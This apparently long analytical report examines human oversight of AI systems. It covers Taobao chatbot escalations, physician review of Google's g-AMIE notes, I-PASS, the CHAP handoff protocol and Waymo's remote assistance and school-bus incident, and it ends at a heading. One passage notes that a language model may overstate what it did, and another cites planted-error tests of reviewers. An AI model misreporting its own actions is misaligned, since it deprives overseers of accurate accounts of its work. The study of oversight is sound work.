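Wang and colleagues matched chats on facts known at the start, such as the type of problem, the customer's history, the worker's past performance, and how negative and urgent the first message was. But they sorted the supervised chats by what happened later. Emotional escalations by definition involve a customer who became frustrated or doubtful. Each was matched with a chat that began similarly, but most customers in those matched chats may have stayed calm.

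This can produce a large gap even if the agent does no harm. Suppose one customer in ten becomes frustrated whoever answers, and frustrated customers give a rating of 2 while everyone else gives a 4. The matched control chats would average 3.8. The frustrated customers in the treatment group would still give a 2, so the comparison would show a loss of 1.8 points that the agent didn't cause.

On a scale from 1 (neutral) to 5 (severely negative), the first messages of customers in emotional escalations averaged 1.73, slightly calmer than the 1.84 in technical escalations. These customers may have started calm and become angry because the agent failed them. But a first message of about ten words reveals little about a customer's patience or the difficulty of the case, so the scores don't establish whether the agent caused the anger.

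Selection affects the other groups too. Workers chose when to step in, and they may have picked chats they thought they could save. The unescalated chats were probably easier than average, because nothing in them had set off an alarm. Harder customers are therefore unlikely to explain the low ratings of those chats, and the true effect of leaving those customers with the agent could be even worse than −0.858.

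Weighted by the number of chats, the matched results imply an average rating loss of about 0.45 points, close to the 0.412 from the randomised comparison. This suggests that the matching did not greatly distort the overall effect on ratings, but it can't show whether the matching divided that effect correctly among the triggers.

Alibaba could run a better test by setting the frustration alarm to go off at the first sign of irritation in a randomly chosen half of the supervised chats and leaving it unchanged in the other half. If earlier alarms improved ratings and reduced repeat contacts, late takeover would be part of the cause. The experiment would also measure the added interruptions to workers, since a more sensitive alarm would go off in some chats that the agent would have finished without trouble.

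### Specialist supervisors or mixed roles

All the treated workers both supervised the agent and handled ordinary chats from start to finish. Wang and colleagues also consider a specialist team that would only monitor the agent and take over when necessary. Specialists could watch more closely and might notice a customer's irritation before the algorithm did.

Specialisation would have drawbacks. Workers who no longer handle whole cases may gradually lose the knowledge of customers' problems that they need after a technical escalation. The small improvement in ordinary chats might also disappear if it came from giving workers with mixed roles more time for those chats.

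Specialists would also meet more angry customers than workers in a mixed role. At Taobao, about 13% of the supervised chats that reached a person did so because the algorithm detected frustration, and some worker-initiated escalations also involved frustrated customers. In a mixed role, only about 0.5% of chats were emotional escalations. In Tuck School of Business' *Even With Humans in the Loop, Agentic AI Systems Struggle*, co-author Lauren Lu warns that specialists would face "negative customer emotions all the time", which is an exaggeration at Taobao's rates, and recommends extra training, incentives and recognition.

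Mixed roles spread this strain and keep workers in practice, but a worker who is typing to two other customers may not notice trouble in a third chat. Workers still stepped in before the algorithms in 12.3% of the matched supervised chats, so the role does not prevent early takeover. A better alarm could make the role depend less on workers' attention.

The experiment compared mixed roles with having no AI agent at all. It had no group of specialists, so it does not show which of the two designs is better. For a company like Taobao in 2024, where about 6% of chats were eligible, mixed roles look like the safer choice, since most of the benefit came from the other 94%. The case for specialists is stronger when the agent handles more of the work, because fewer ordinary chats remain to benefit and more customers depend on good supervision. A company could also rotate workers between the two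 jobs so that nobody spends months only on the agent's failures.

### Results from newer systems

Alibaba ran the experiment three months after introducing the agent. Language models have improved a great deal since August 2024, so technical escalations have probably become rarer for the same kinds of request. *PersonaChatBench* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 recent models with simulated users. On customer-service tasks the best model, Gemini 3.8, scored 94 out of 100, though the weakest scored only 23. Across the test's six kinds of task, a model that completed the task well did not necessarily meet the user's other needs, such as plain language. That resembles Taobao's unescalated chats, in which ratings fell without a clear change in repeat contacts.

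A newer system also supports the finding that people can deal with technical escalations without a loss of quality. *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows* (Borovkov, Rykov and colleagues, 2026) describes a support system in which one model proposes each step and a second estimates how likely a human operator is to approve it. If the estimate for an important step is below a set threshold, the operator takes over. The system completed 45% of sessions alone and cut operators' active time per customer from 227 to 139 seconds, with no significant change in how correctly it resolved cases. But operators who reviewed its suggestions accepted only 51% of its proposed messages to customers, compared with 87% of its clicks on buttons and other controls.

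Customers' opinions of AI agents may have improved as well. In *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale*, Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues (2026) scored satisfaction with five agents at the digital bank Nubank, based on how likely customers were to recommend the service. Four of the agents scored within about 1 to 10 percentage points of expert human staff. The fifth, which helps people with overdue loans, was 23.6 points behind.

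These gaps cannot be compared directly with Taobao's, because customers were not randomly assigned to an AI agent or a person. As Gupta and colleagues note, a company can raise its AI's score by sending frustrated customers and hard cases to people. This also makes the AI look better by comparison, because the human staff get the customers who are hardest to please. One version of Nubank's card-delivery agent added frustration detection and earlier escalation, but later versions made other changes, so the overall improvement cannot be used to tell how much the earlier handoffs helped.

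Frustration is still hard to detect reliably. *Helping Customers in Distress* (2026) describes an AI agent that questions distressed customers and decides where to send them. More than 90% of its handoffs were appropriate, and it made more than 90% of the handoffs it should have. But automated and human evaluators agreed only about 60% of the time on subjective qualities such as empathy and frustration, compared with 76–92% on objective ones. If evaluators disagree that often about who is frustrated, a company that lowers its alarm threshold should expect many false alarms.

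Taobao's agent had a designated worker for every chat, but other companies' customers may not get a prompt handoff. *The AI service paradox* (2026), an article in *Beijing Review*, reports that Chinese consumers were still complaining in the first half of 2026 about how hard it was to get past a chatbot to a person.

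## What a physician receives from an AI that interviews patients

At Taobao, a worker usually took over because the AI agent had got stuck or upset the customer. A handoff can also be planned for every case, as in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) adapted Google's chatbot AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) to interview patients by text without giving them individual medical advice. The new version, guardrailed AMIE or g-AMIE, then drafts a note and a message to the patient for a physician to review later. Every case goes to a physician, however confident the AI is, because only a licensed professional may take responsibility for a diagnosis or treatment.

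### How g-AMIE works

The interview program first collects the patient's history. It then draws up a list of possible diagnoses and asks questions to help tell them apart. At the end, it summarises the information it has gathered, invites corrections and tells the patient that a physician will receive the transcript.

A separate guardrail program checks each reply before the patient sees it. If the reply contains a diagnosis tailored to the patient, or a recommendation such as a medicine, test, referral or lifestyle change, the program rewrites it, with at most three attempts. Vedadi and colleagues added this check because a model trained to be helpful may give such advice when a worried patient presses for an answer. When one patient asked about cancer, g-AMIE acknowledged the worry and replied that it couldn't give a diagnosis.

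After the interview, another program writes a SOAP note, a standard type of medical note with four parts: what the patient reports (subjective), measurements and examination results (objective), the likely diagnoses (assessment) and the next steps (plan). It also drafts a message to the patient explaining the diagnosis and plan.

The physician sees all of this on one screen, which Vedadi and colleagues designed with the help of ten practising physicians. The transcript is on the left, the note in the middle and the message on the right. The physician can edit the note and the drafted message, and must sign the message before the patient receives any advice. Instead of signing, the physician can ask for a follow-up consultation.

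### A test with actors

Vedadi and colleagues tested g-AMIE on 60 invented cases. An actor played each case three times by text chat: once with g-AMIE, once with an early-career primary care physician, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. Like g-AMIE, the clinicians had to take the history, withhold advice, and write a note and a message. More experienced physicians then reviewed all the drafts without knowing whether a person or an AI had done the interview, and 19 other physicians rated the results.

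| | g-AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews without individual advice | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| Red-flag symptoms covered | 64.2% | 51.7% | 40.0% |
| First-listed diagnosis correct | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Message approved, with or without edits | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80.0% |
| Overall quality after review rated favourably | 68.3% | 43.3% | 35.0% |

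The figures for advice are less certain than they look, because just one rater judged each interview. When three raters labelled earlier AMIE conversations for advice, they agreed only 80% of the time.

The comparison also favours g-AMIE for reasons unrelated to medical skill. Physicians normally tell patients what they think is wrong, and those in the study had not been trained to withhold this or to consult by text. Vedadi and colleagues, who all work for Google's parent company, acknowledge that the study probably underestimates clinicians. The study gives stronger support to the claim that an AI can take a thorough history within strict limits than to any ranking of AI and clinicians.

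### What the review added

Physicians' edits during the review improved g-AMIE's list of possible diagnoses in about 4 of the 60 cases and made it worse in 13. Some decline was likely, since a good list has more room to get worse than better. By comparison, edits improved the early-career physicians' lists in 12 cases.

Reviewers were better at correcting facts. In one case, g-AMIE overlooked the patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and therefore rated an inflamed gallbladder as less likely. A physician with only the note could not have noticed this, but reviewers could see the transcript on the same screen. Vedadi and colleagues report that reviewers consistently corrected such mistakes. Many other edits only shortened g-AMIE's long notes, often by deleting the reasons for the diagnosis.

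The raters judged the final decision appropriate in only half of g-AMIE's cases. In 43.3% they thought the physician had not edited the message properly, and in 6.7% that there was too little information to send one. They judged even fewer decisions appropriate when the drafts came from clinicians, 40.0% in one group and 28.3% in the other.

Reviewing a g-AMIE case took a physician about 40% less time than a full text consultation. But the time for full consultations comes from an earlier study, and the saving doesn't account for any further time needed when the physician declines to sign, which happened in 4 of the 60 cases. If each of those patients then needed a full consultation, the saving would be about a third. Physicians also found reviewing demanding, and some wanted an easier way to contact the patient directly.

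### Real patients at a Boston clinic

An actor has a script and a known diagnosis, while real patients may forget which medicines they take or reveal halfway through the interview that they are worried about something else. An actor also doesn't get sicker while a note waits for review, so the study could not measure the harm that a long handoff delay might cause.

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) reports on 100 real patients who chatted with a newer version of AMIE up to five days before an urgent-care appointment. This version told patients about possible diagnoses. A physician watched every chat live, and the patient's clinician received the transcript and a summary before the appointment. The study therefore did not test g-AMIE's combination of withheld advice and later review.

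The supervising physicians never had to stop a chat for safety reasons, but with 100 chats, the true rate of such stops could be as high as about 3%. They stepped in three times to clarify or correct something, once because AMIE had placed a past operation in the future. Two other patients had to leave the study because they wanted to discuss something other than the recorded reason for their visit. The clinic had excluded patients who had mental-health complaints, were known to be pregnant or had only a phone, so the study provides little evidence about those groups.

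Blinded raters found AMIE's diagnoses about as good as the clinicians' but rated the clinicians' treatment plans as more practical and more cost-effective. AMIE wrote its plans only for research, and neither patients nor clinicians saw them.

Clinicians often had no chance to read the handoff package, as they reported in 16 of the 60 surveys they completed. AMIE was not connected to the clinic's medical records, so staff had to email each transcript. Some clinicians disliked receiving it outside the time they set aside for preparation, because they then had to review the same patient twice. When a junior doctor saw the patient, the supervising physician was not sent the transcript. Clinicians who had read the package rated it helpful in 75% of their 44 surveys, and in 57% they reported that it had definitely or probably changed what they did.

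Some services have a clinician check the AI's replies much sooner. Vedadi and colleagues describe Mo, a chatbot from the telehealth company Alan. A general practitioner must rate each of Mo's replies within 15 minutes and can edit the reply or take over the chat. This limits how long a bad answer can go uncorrected, but physicians must be available whenever patients are chatting.

### I-PASS, a handoff programme for hospital doctors

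Hospitals have tested what a handoff should contain when doctors change shifts. One format, I-PASS, is named after its five elements: illness severity, patient summary, action list, situation awareness and contingency plans, and synthesis by the receiver, in which the incoming doctor repeats the main points back.

Starmer, Spector and colleagues (2014) introduced the I-PASS handoff program among junior doctors on children's wards at nine hospitals. *Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program* compares the six months before the introduction with six months afterwards, at the same time of year. Per 100 admissions, medical errors fell by 23%, from 24.5 to 18.8, and preventable harm fell by 30%, from 4.7 to 3.3 events. Spoken handoffs still took about two and a half minutes per patient.

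The study had no control group, so other changes at the hospitals could have contributed. But the rate of harm that doctors could not have prevented hardly changed, so a general change in patients or record-keeping is a less likely explanation. Handoffs became more complete at all nine hospitals, but errors fell significantly at only six. Better handoffs do not always measurably benefit patients. Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues (2022), in *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention*, found improvements in eight of nine handoff elements after 18 months but no significant change in readmissions.

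Two differences make it doubtful that a machine using the same headings would get the same result. I-PASS came with a two-hour workshop, role-play and feedback from senior doctors, and the study cannot separate the effect of the headings from that of the training. The physicians who reviewed g-AMIE's notes had only general instructions. I-PASS handoffs are also conversations, in which a colleague can correct a misunderstanding or add something missing from the written note. A physician who opens g-AMIE's note hours later can consult only the transcript.

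A language model may also make different mistakes from a doctor. Where a tired doctor may leave a heading blank, which is easy to see, a model can fill it with fluent text that nothing the patient said supports. Even for handoffs between people, most of the evidence comes from doctors in training, and *I-PASS-Based Handoff Pilot in a High-Volume Urban Hospital* calls for more attention to how well the method lasts with experienced physicians.

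### A handoff package for one patient

Suppose that Marta, who is 46, writes to her clinic at 14:00 on a Tuesday about a pain under her ribs. An AI interviews her under g-AMIE's rules. A good handoff package might look like this:

| Item | Entry for Marta |
|---|---|
| Request | Wants to know whether the pain can wait until her appointment next Monday |
| Findings | Reports three days of pain under the right ribs, worst after fatty meals; vomited once; takes no medicines |
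| Actions taken | Took a history and sent the clinic's standard emergency instructions; gave no diagnosis or treatment advice |
| Not asked or checked | Marta left before the question about yellow skin or dark urine; she has no thermometer; nobody has examined her |
| Reason for escalation | Only a physician may advise her; she needs an answer today because an inflamed gallbladder is possible |
| Suggestion (AI draft) | Gallstone pain most likely; examine her today and consider blood tests and an ultrasound scan |

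A SOAP note has sections for the findings and the suggestion but none for questions that nobody asked. If Marta's note left out fever, the physician could not tell whether she had none or her temperature was unknown. g-AMIE missed about a third of the red-flag symptoms in the test, so such gaps will be common. An entry for these gaps should still be short and list only those that could change the decision, since, as Vedadi and colleagues point out, a good clinician does not ask about every possible red flag.

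I-PASS deals with a similar problem in its action list. When Starmer and colleagues checked written handoffs, they counted the list as complete if it contained tasks or stated that there was nothing to do, but not if it was blank.

The AI's suggestion comes last so that the physician reads the evidence first, and it is labeled as a draft so that the physician does not mistake it for a colleague's decision. The software should list the actions taken using its own log, because a language model may overstate what it did.

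### Explicit abstentions and questions with a deadline

Software also needs to distinguish a deliberate handoff from a failure. In *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)*, Shahid, Suttie and Black (2026), of the company Brightbeam AI, propose a standard set of messages for work that people and AI agents share. They point out that in current systems an agent that declines to decide may look the same as one that has timed out. CHAP therefore gives abstention its own message, with a category such as insufficient evidence, conflicting policies or a limit on the agent's authority. Marta's case belongs in the last category, because even an AI that was certain of the diagnosis would have to pass the case on.

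Under CHAP, an agent can also ask a person one narrow question in the middle of a task, with a fixed choice of answers, a deadline and a default for when time runs out. In one example, a company's chatbot asks the HR department whether parental leave is the same for adoption as for a biological child. If nobody answers by 17:00, the chatbot treats the matter as needing a case-by-case decision.

For Marta, the question could be whether she should come in today, with an answer due by 16:00. If no one answers by then, a sensible default would be to alert the on-call physician. Sending Marta the unsigned draft would bypass the review, and doing nothing would leave her waiting with a possible infection.

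CHAP can also record each edit with a reason and mark whether the person kept the original decision or replaced it. These records would help a clinic interpret edits like those in the g-AMIE test, because they would show whether a physician only cut a few sentences from a note or changed the diagnosis.

CHAP is a draft specification and provides no evidence that these messages improve decisions. Two versions of the software, written in different programming languages, pass the same tests, but this shows only that programs can exchange the messages. Shahid and colleagues list pilots and comparative studies as future work and acknowledge that the protocol cannot stop a person from approving a draft without reading it.

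### Whether a draft anchors the physician

Even a physician who reads the draft carefully may be prone to *anchoring*, the tendency to stay too close to the first answer one sees. After reading "gallstone pain most likely", Marta's physician might not look hard for another cause. Brodeur and colleagues report that physicians who supervised the chats in Boston warned of this risk.

The g-AMIE test could not measure anchoring because every reviewer saw a draft, and its results are mixed. Reviewers readily changed the AI's work and sometimes replaced a good list of diagnoses with a worse one, which is the opposite of anchoring. But the first-listed diagnosis was wrong in about 18% of cases, and edits improved the list in only about 7%. Anchoring could explain why reviewers did not correct more mistakes, but so could the difficulty of diagnosing a patient from a transcript.

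Anchoring may also have affected the Boston results. AMIE's list included the final diagnosis in 90% of cases. But in 52 of the 98 cases, no test confirmed that diagnosis, so it rested on the judgement of clinicians who may already have read AMIE's list. AMIE's accuracy tended to be higher in these cases than in the 46 with a confirming test. Some clinicians may have adopted AMIE's suggestions, or the cases that needed no test may have been easier.

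Planted mistakes allow a more direct test of how carefully people review an AI's work. Anthropic's paid testers usually missed the dangerous command planted among their permission prompts, but fatigue may have mattered more there than anchoring. To isolate anchoring, researchers could randomly assign physicians to review the same transcript with no draft, a correct draft, or a draft with a planted wrong diagnosis. If physicians given the wrong draft did worse than those given none, the draft would be the cause. Comparing the correct-draft group with the no-draft group would show how much a clinic would lose by not using drafts.

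One proposed remedy is to show the physician the AI's conclusions later. Radiologists in the MASAI trial read each image before they switched on the AI's marks. A review screen could hide the assessment, plan and patient message until the physician has entered a provisional diagnosis. This would take time and might use up much of the time saving that makes g-AMIE attractive.

An easier option is to list the reasons against the leading diagnosis next to the reasons for it, as Strong and colleagues' system does for uncertain cases. Reviewers of g-AMIE's notes often deleted its reasoning to save space, so the screen might have to show the reasons separately from the note that goes into the patient's record. Vedadi and colleagues expect that reviewers would also do better with more training.

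A clinic could hide the AI's draft from physicians only when a missed diagnosis would be dangerous, and in a small random sample of other cases. The sample would show how often physicians reach a different diagnosis when they have not seen the AI's.

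## Remote assistance for Waymo's driverless cars: a backlog and a wrong answer

A patient can often wait a few hours while a physician reviews an AI's notes, but a driverless car that needs an answer may be stopped in a traffic lane. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, has staff who answer its cars' requests for help. During a blackout in San Francisco in December 2025, many of the answers came late. In Austin three weeks later, a wrong answer led a car to pass a school bus that was picking up children.

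### How a car asks a question

Waymo calls these people remote assistance agents. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that an agent responds when a car's software sends a specific request for information, and that the software can use or reject the advice. The software stays in charge of the case, and agents do not steer the cars or watch them continuously.

In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one agent for every 43 cars. About half work in Arizona and Michigan and half in the Philippines, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*. The 70 include a US team that deals with collisions and emergency crews.

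Such a ratio can work only if few cars need help at the same moment. Outsiders cannot check how often cars need help. Senator Edward J. Markey of Massachusetts put that question to seven companies, including Waymo and Tesla, and all seven refused to answer, according to his office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026).

Waymo does publish its *network latency*, the time a signal takes to travel between a car and an agent. The median is about 150 milliseconds each way for agents in the United States and 250 for those abroad, so a question and its answer together spend roughly 0.3 to 0.5 seconds in transit. The handoff delay depends on how many other cars are waiting, and it can last minutes. Latency matters most when a person drives the car remotely, as Tesla's staff can at up to 10 miles an hour. Research cited by Markey's office suggests that 300 milliseconds can make remote driving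 dangerous. A stationary car waiting for a yes or no can probably tolerate more, although no study has established how much.

### The blackout of 20 December 2025

A fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the power company's customers there, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns, but sometimes a car asked a human agent to confirm that it could go and waited for the reply. Waymo says in *Autonomously navigating the real world* that it introduced these checks out of caution when the service was new.

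Waymo (2026) later gave the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates its taxi service, a timeline of the day.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 | The first signals go dark, and the cars cross them without notable trouble |
| 15:00 | Waymo starts returning some cars to the depot because its own buildings have lost power |
| 17:00 | Requests for confirmation rise far above normal, and agents take longer to reply |
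| 17:55 | Waymo suspends its taxi service and hurries to park or recall the cars |
| Next day | Service resumes except where the power is still out |

The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, so they could usually handle them. But cars waiting for confirmation blocked junctions that were already congested. One passenger in a stuck car tried to reach customer support for about three minutes, then gave up and walked, according to Transport Topics (2025).

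The most serious effects were on emergency services. According to a summary of a March 2026 city hearing by the county's transportation authority, SFCTA, at least three Waymo cars got in the way of emergency crews. They delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. Waymo told the hearing that the surge in requests had also slowed its answers on the phone line for first responders. In one case, city staff waited almost an hour for a response.

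### Whether 1,500 cars stalled

Waymo's filing lists 1,593 stops of two minutes or more between noon and 11 p.m. Only 829 of its cars entered the affected area during those hours, so some must have stopped more than once. SFCTA reports more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, and the Office of Senator Dave Cortese gives a similar figure in *Senator Cortese's SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles*. Both have mistaken the number of stops for the number of vehicles.

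The count of 1,593 stops is a rough measure of the backlog because it includes cars held up by ordinary congestion and omits waits shorter than two minutes. In over 96% of the stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. People had to retrieve the rest, which is consistent with the 63 manual retrievals SFCTA reports (just under 4% of the stops). Some of the retrieved cars had parked out of the way of traffic.

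The total time that cars blocked the road would be more useful than the number of stops, because a two-minute stop and a forty-minute stop each add one to that number. Waymo declined to tell the hearing how long its cars had blocked traffic.

### Why staffing for the average fails

The rates in this example are invented, since Waymo does not disclose how often its cars ask for help. Suppose each of the 70 agents needs 30 seconds per answer, so together they can answer 140 requests a minute. On an ordinary day, 40 requests arrive each minute, and the agents are busy 29% of the time. If the cars ask independently of one another, between 20 and 60 requests will arrive in nearly every minute, and cars will hardly ever wait.

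Then the power fails across a large part of a city, and requests rise to 200 a minute, 60 more than the agents can handle. After ten minutes 600 cars are waiting, and the last of them will wait about 4.3 more minutes (600 / 140). If requests then fall back to 40 a minute, the agents need another six minutes to clear the queue.

Those ten minutes raise the day's average from 40 requests a minute to about 41. A manager who set staffing by that average would see no reason to add anyone. A manager who used the simple queue formula would get no warning either, because the formula assumes that requests arrive independently.

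A real surge would differ from this one. A waiting car presumably sends no further requests, so the queue cannot exceed the number of cars in the area, and a queue of 600 would include most of the 829 cars that Waymo had there over the whole day. But agents may need longer for each answer when the streets are chaotic, and at 45 seconds per answer they could clear only 93 requests a minute. A stopped car may also block the cars behind it, causing them to stop and ask for help. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith points out in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that images from the blackout show some robotaxis blocking others.

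### Fewer questions, triage and a safer default

Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies the safety of self-driving cars, told Fortune that the blackout had exposed an "operational management failure". He saw no sign of a software failure in the cars. He thought Waymo could not deal with so many cars needing help at once and should have suspended service as soon as they began to have trouble. According to Waymo's timeline, the trouble began at about 5 p.m., almost an hour before the company suspended service.

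An earlier suspension would probably have helped, but not immediately, because cars already on the road still had to cross dark junctions to reach a depot or a parking place. It would also have left people without rides. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the city's rail services were cut back that evening too.

Koopman's distinction between operations and software is also less clear than it sounds, because the software determined when a car would request confirmation and made it wait until an agent replied. A check that adds little work for agents in a small fleet can overwhelm them when hundreds of cars request it during the same event.

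Waymo has since changed the check and can now mark a region as having a blackout, which gives the cars more context and reduces their requests. This is probably the most effective remedy, since hundreds of cars were sending requests because of the same event. In the invented example, cutting requests by 30%, to 140 a minute, would stop the queue from growing. Doing the same with staff would take 30 more agents, who would have little to do on most other days.

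With fewer confirmations, cars more often decide without a human check at junctions where they used to be uncertain. Whether this is safe depends on how often agents told a car not to go, which Waymo could find out from its own records. If agents almost always confirmed the car's plan, the checks mostly added delay.

Waymo also has a new internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dead signals, and it told the city hearing that it had created a form of triage for operational problems. Smith suspects that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests can cause longer delays than a shortage of agents alone would. If one car is blocking five others, answering its request first may free all six, while answering requests in order of arrival could leave them stuck. A car in the path of an ambulance should come first. But triage only changes which cars wait, and in a large enough surge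 many will still wait too long.

A car therefore needs a default action for when no agent responds in time. During the blackout, the default was to stay put, which avoids a collision at the junction but can block the street. Markey's office reports that companies often design their cars to pull over if they cannot reach an agent in time, yet some of Waymo's cars remained at the junctions. A better default for a dark signal might be to wait for a short fixed time, then proceed as at a four-way stop if the way is clear, and otherwise pull out of traffic.

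Smith argues that the default affects how to classify the technology. Waymo describes its system as Level 4, which means that within its permitted area it should handle failures and reach a safe stop without human help. If a car simply pauses in a live lane where a human driver would not, Smith thinks it is arguably more accurate to call the system Level 3, the category for systems that still need a person to take over.

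A car's default response when nobody answers would matter even more in an earthquake that brought down the mobile network, because no number of agents could help. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Koopman says regulators should demand some proof that companies can handle an earthquake. Legal scholars quoted by Smart Cities Dive propose mandatory simulations of different emergencies. A simulation could test whether cars clear the road when nobody answers, which ordinary driving would not show.

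### The school bus in Austin

For some questions, the car should stay stopped by default. Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus that is showing its stop signals. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is the federal agency that investigates transport accidents. Its report *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an incident on East Oltorf Street in Austin on 12 January 2026.

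At about 7:55 a.m., in clear daylight, a school bus stopped to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. It sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to a remote agent in Novi, Michigan, who answered "No". The car then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. There was no crash, and nobody was hurt.

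The car had correctly stopped before it requested help, and it would have obeyed the law by waiting until the bus left, so consulting a person made the result worse. Five human drivers made the same mistake, four before the Waymo passed the bus and one after. Perhaps the agent saw other traffic moving and concluded that the signals were off, but the NTSB has not explained why the agent gave the wrong answer.

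An agent can answer a narrow yes-or-no question quickly, which keeps the queue short, and the software does not have to interpret free text. But the question in Austin asked both whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were active. A "No" could mean that the agent saw a different kind of vehicle or a school bus with its lights off. It could also mean that the agent could not see any lights in the image, which would not justify driving on.

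Waymo could ask the agent separately whether the red lights are flashing and whether a stop arm is out, and allow "cannot tell" as an answer to each. The car would move only after a "no" to both. This would take the agent a few seconds longer and would not prevent every mistake, but it would stop the software from treating a poor view as permission to go.

### When the car should reject an answer

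Every company that Markey questioned assured him that its software would ignore dangerous advice, but the Austin car followed such advice. A car can easily reject advice to drive into a pedestrian it has detected, but it is harder for it to reject a wrong answer about something it requested help with. If its software could detect the error, it probably wouldn't have needed help.

The software can still weigh the answer against its own evidence. Suppose, with invented figures, that a car estimates a 90% chance that the bus's signals are active, and that agents answer this question wrongly 2% of the time. After a "No", the chance that the signals are active is

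(0.90 × 0.02) / (0.90 × 0.02 + 0.10 × 0.98) ≈ 0.16

The numerator is the probability that the signals are active and the agent is wrong. The denominator adds the probability that the signals are off and the agent is right. After a "No" from an agent who is right 98% of the time, there is still a 16% chance that the car is about to pass children boarding a bus. If the car had initially put the chance of active signals at 50%, the chance after a "No" would be 2%.

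Passing an active bus is also much worse than waiting for no reason. If it is 1,000 times as bad, the car should go only when the chance of active signals is below about 0.1%. A second "No" from another agent would reduce the 16% to about 0.4%, which is still too high, and two agents who see the same poor image may make the same mistake. On these figures, there is little point in asking straight away, because the car should stay whichever answer it gets. It should wait until it can see that the signals are off or the bus has left. If the bus is parked for the day, asking after several minutes is more useful, because the long wait is evidence that no children are boarding.

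A car that is too cautious and rejects good advice can block a street, just as a car without an answer can. Smith suggests that some cars in San Francisco may have received advice but rejected all of it, though Waymo's explanation of a backlog makes this less likely to be the main cause. How readily the software should overrule an agent therefore depends on what the car will do if the agent is wrong. At a school bus, the software can accept "stay" on weak evidence because a mistake only means a short wait, but it should require much stronger evidence before accepting "go".

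### Investigations and proposed federal rules

The NTSB's findings on Austin, published on 3 March 2026, are preliminary and do not give a probable cause. The agency is also investigating similar incidents in the city, including one on 14 January that involved a bus on a special-needs route. It intends to issue safety recommendations.

In December 2025 Waymo notified the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle-safety regulator, of a recall to update the software in 3,067 vehicles that might pass stopped school buses. On 9 November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether that update was adequate, covering 2,895 vehicles, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Most of the incidents happened after November 2025, when Waymo said it had finished updating the cars. The NTSB has described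 an agent's wrong answer in only one of them, so better answers from agents may not solve the whole problem.

Markey's report of March 2026 found that Waymo was the only one of the seven companies with agents overseas, and that these agents need a local driving licence but not an American one. Average one-way latency ranged from about 100 to 300 milliseconds, and there is no federal standard for it. Markey's office also asks whether the agent in the Austin incident had a US licence and whether high latency had left the agent with outdated information. Neither seems a likely explanation. The agent was in Michigan, and the stop arms were still out when the car passed, so an image a fraction of a second old would have shown them too.

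The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) also announced that he was preparing a bill with standards for agents' location and qualifications, latency, and reporting. The announced standards do not limit how long a car may wait for an agent, and those waits were the main problem in San Francisco. A separate bill that Markey introduced in January would require companies to report unplanned stoppages, which would at least help regulators see such delays.

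Other members of Congress have proposed narrower rules. Hoodline's *Capitol Hill Puts Robot Rigs On A U.S.-Only Leash* (2026) describes a transport bill that would require remote assistants for driverless trucks to work in the United States. ABC7 San Francisco's *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis blocking first* (2026) reports that a bill introduced in July would set national standards to keep driverless cars from impeding emergency crews.

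### California's law on remote assistance

California has gone further with Senate Bill 1246, which its governor signed on 30 September 2026. GovBuddy's *SB 1246* (2026) reproduces the text. From 1 July 2028, companies must have enough communications capacity for the largest number of remote sessions they expect to run at once. They must also have enough staff to respond immediately whenever a car or a caller requests help, unless a wider failure of the mobile network prevents it.

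These duties concern the peak load, which is what matters in a blackout. But each company estimates its peak communications load through its own planning and hazard analysis, so a company that overlooks a citywide blackout could plan for too low a peak. The law also does not define "immediately" for remote assistants, though it keeps an existing rule that a person must answer emergency calls within 30 seconds.

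Earlier versions of the bill required one remote worker for every three cars, and later one for every five, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. With all 3,000 of Waymo's cars on the road, the one-to-five ratio would have required 600 workers instead of 70. That would be ample for a surge, but most of the workers would be idle on ordinary days, and a company would gain nothing by reducing its cars' need for help. The Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization and impose* criticised the ratio as arbitrary. The final law has no ratio.

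The law requires remote drivers, who steer or brake a car from a distance, to work in the United States and hold a licence valid in California. It does not require this of remote assistants, whom it defines separately as people who give a car information or advice. Waymo could therefore continue to use agents in the Philippines.

When a shared system fails and immobilises many cars, a company must immediately tell the local authorities where the cars are and send technicians to any it cannot recover remotely. A court can fine the company up to $10,000 for each car that obstructs emergency work for more than 30 minutes after an official asks for a technician. The fines do not cover the duty to have enough remote staff. The state's main sanction for that duty is to refuse to renew or expand the permit of a company that does not certify its compliance.

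## Whether customers choose a chatbot that may transfer them

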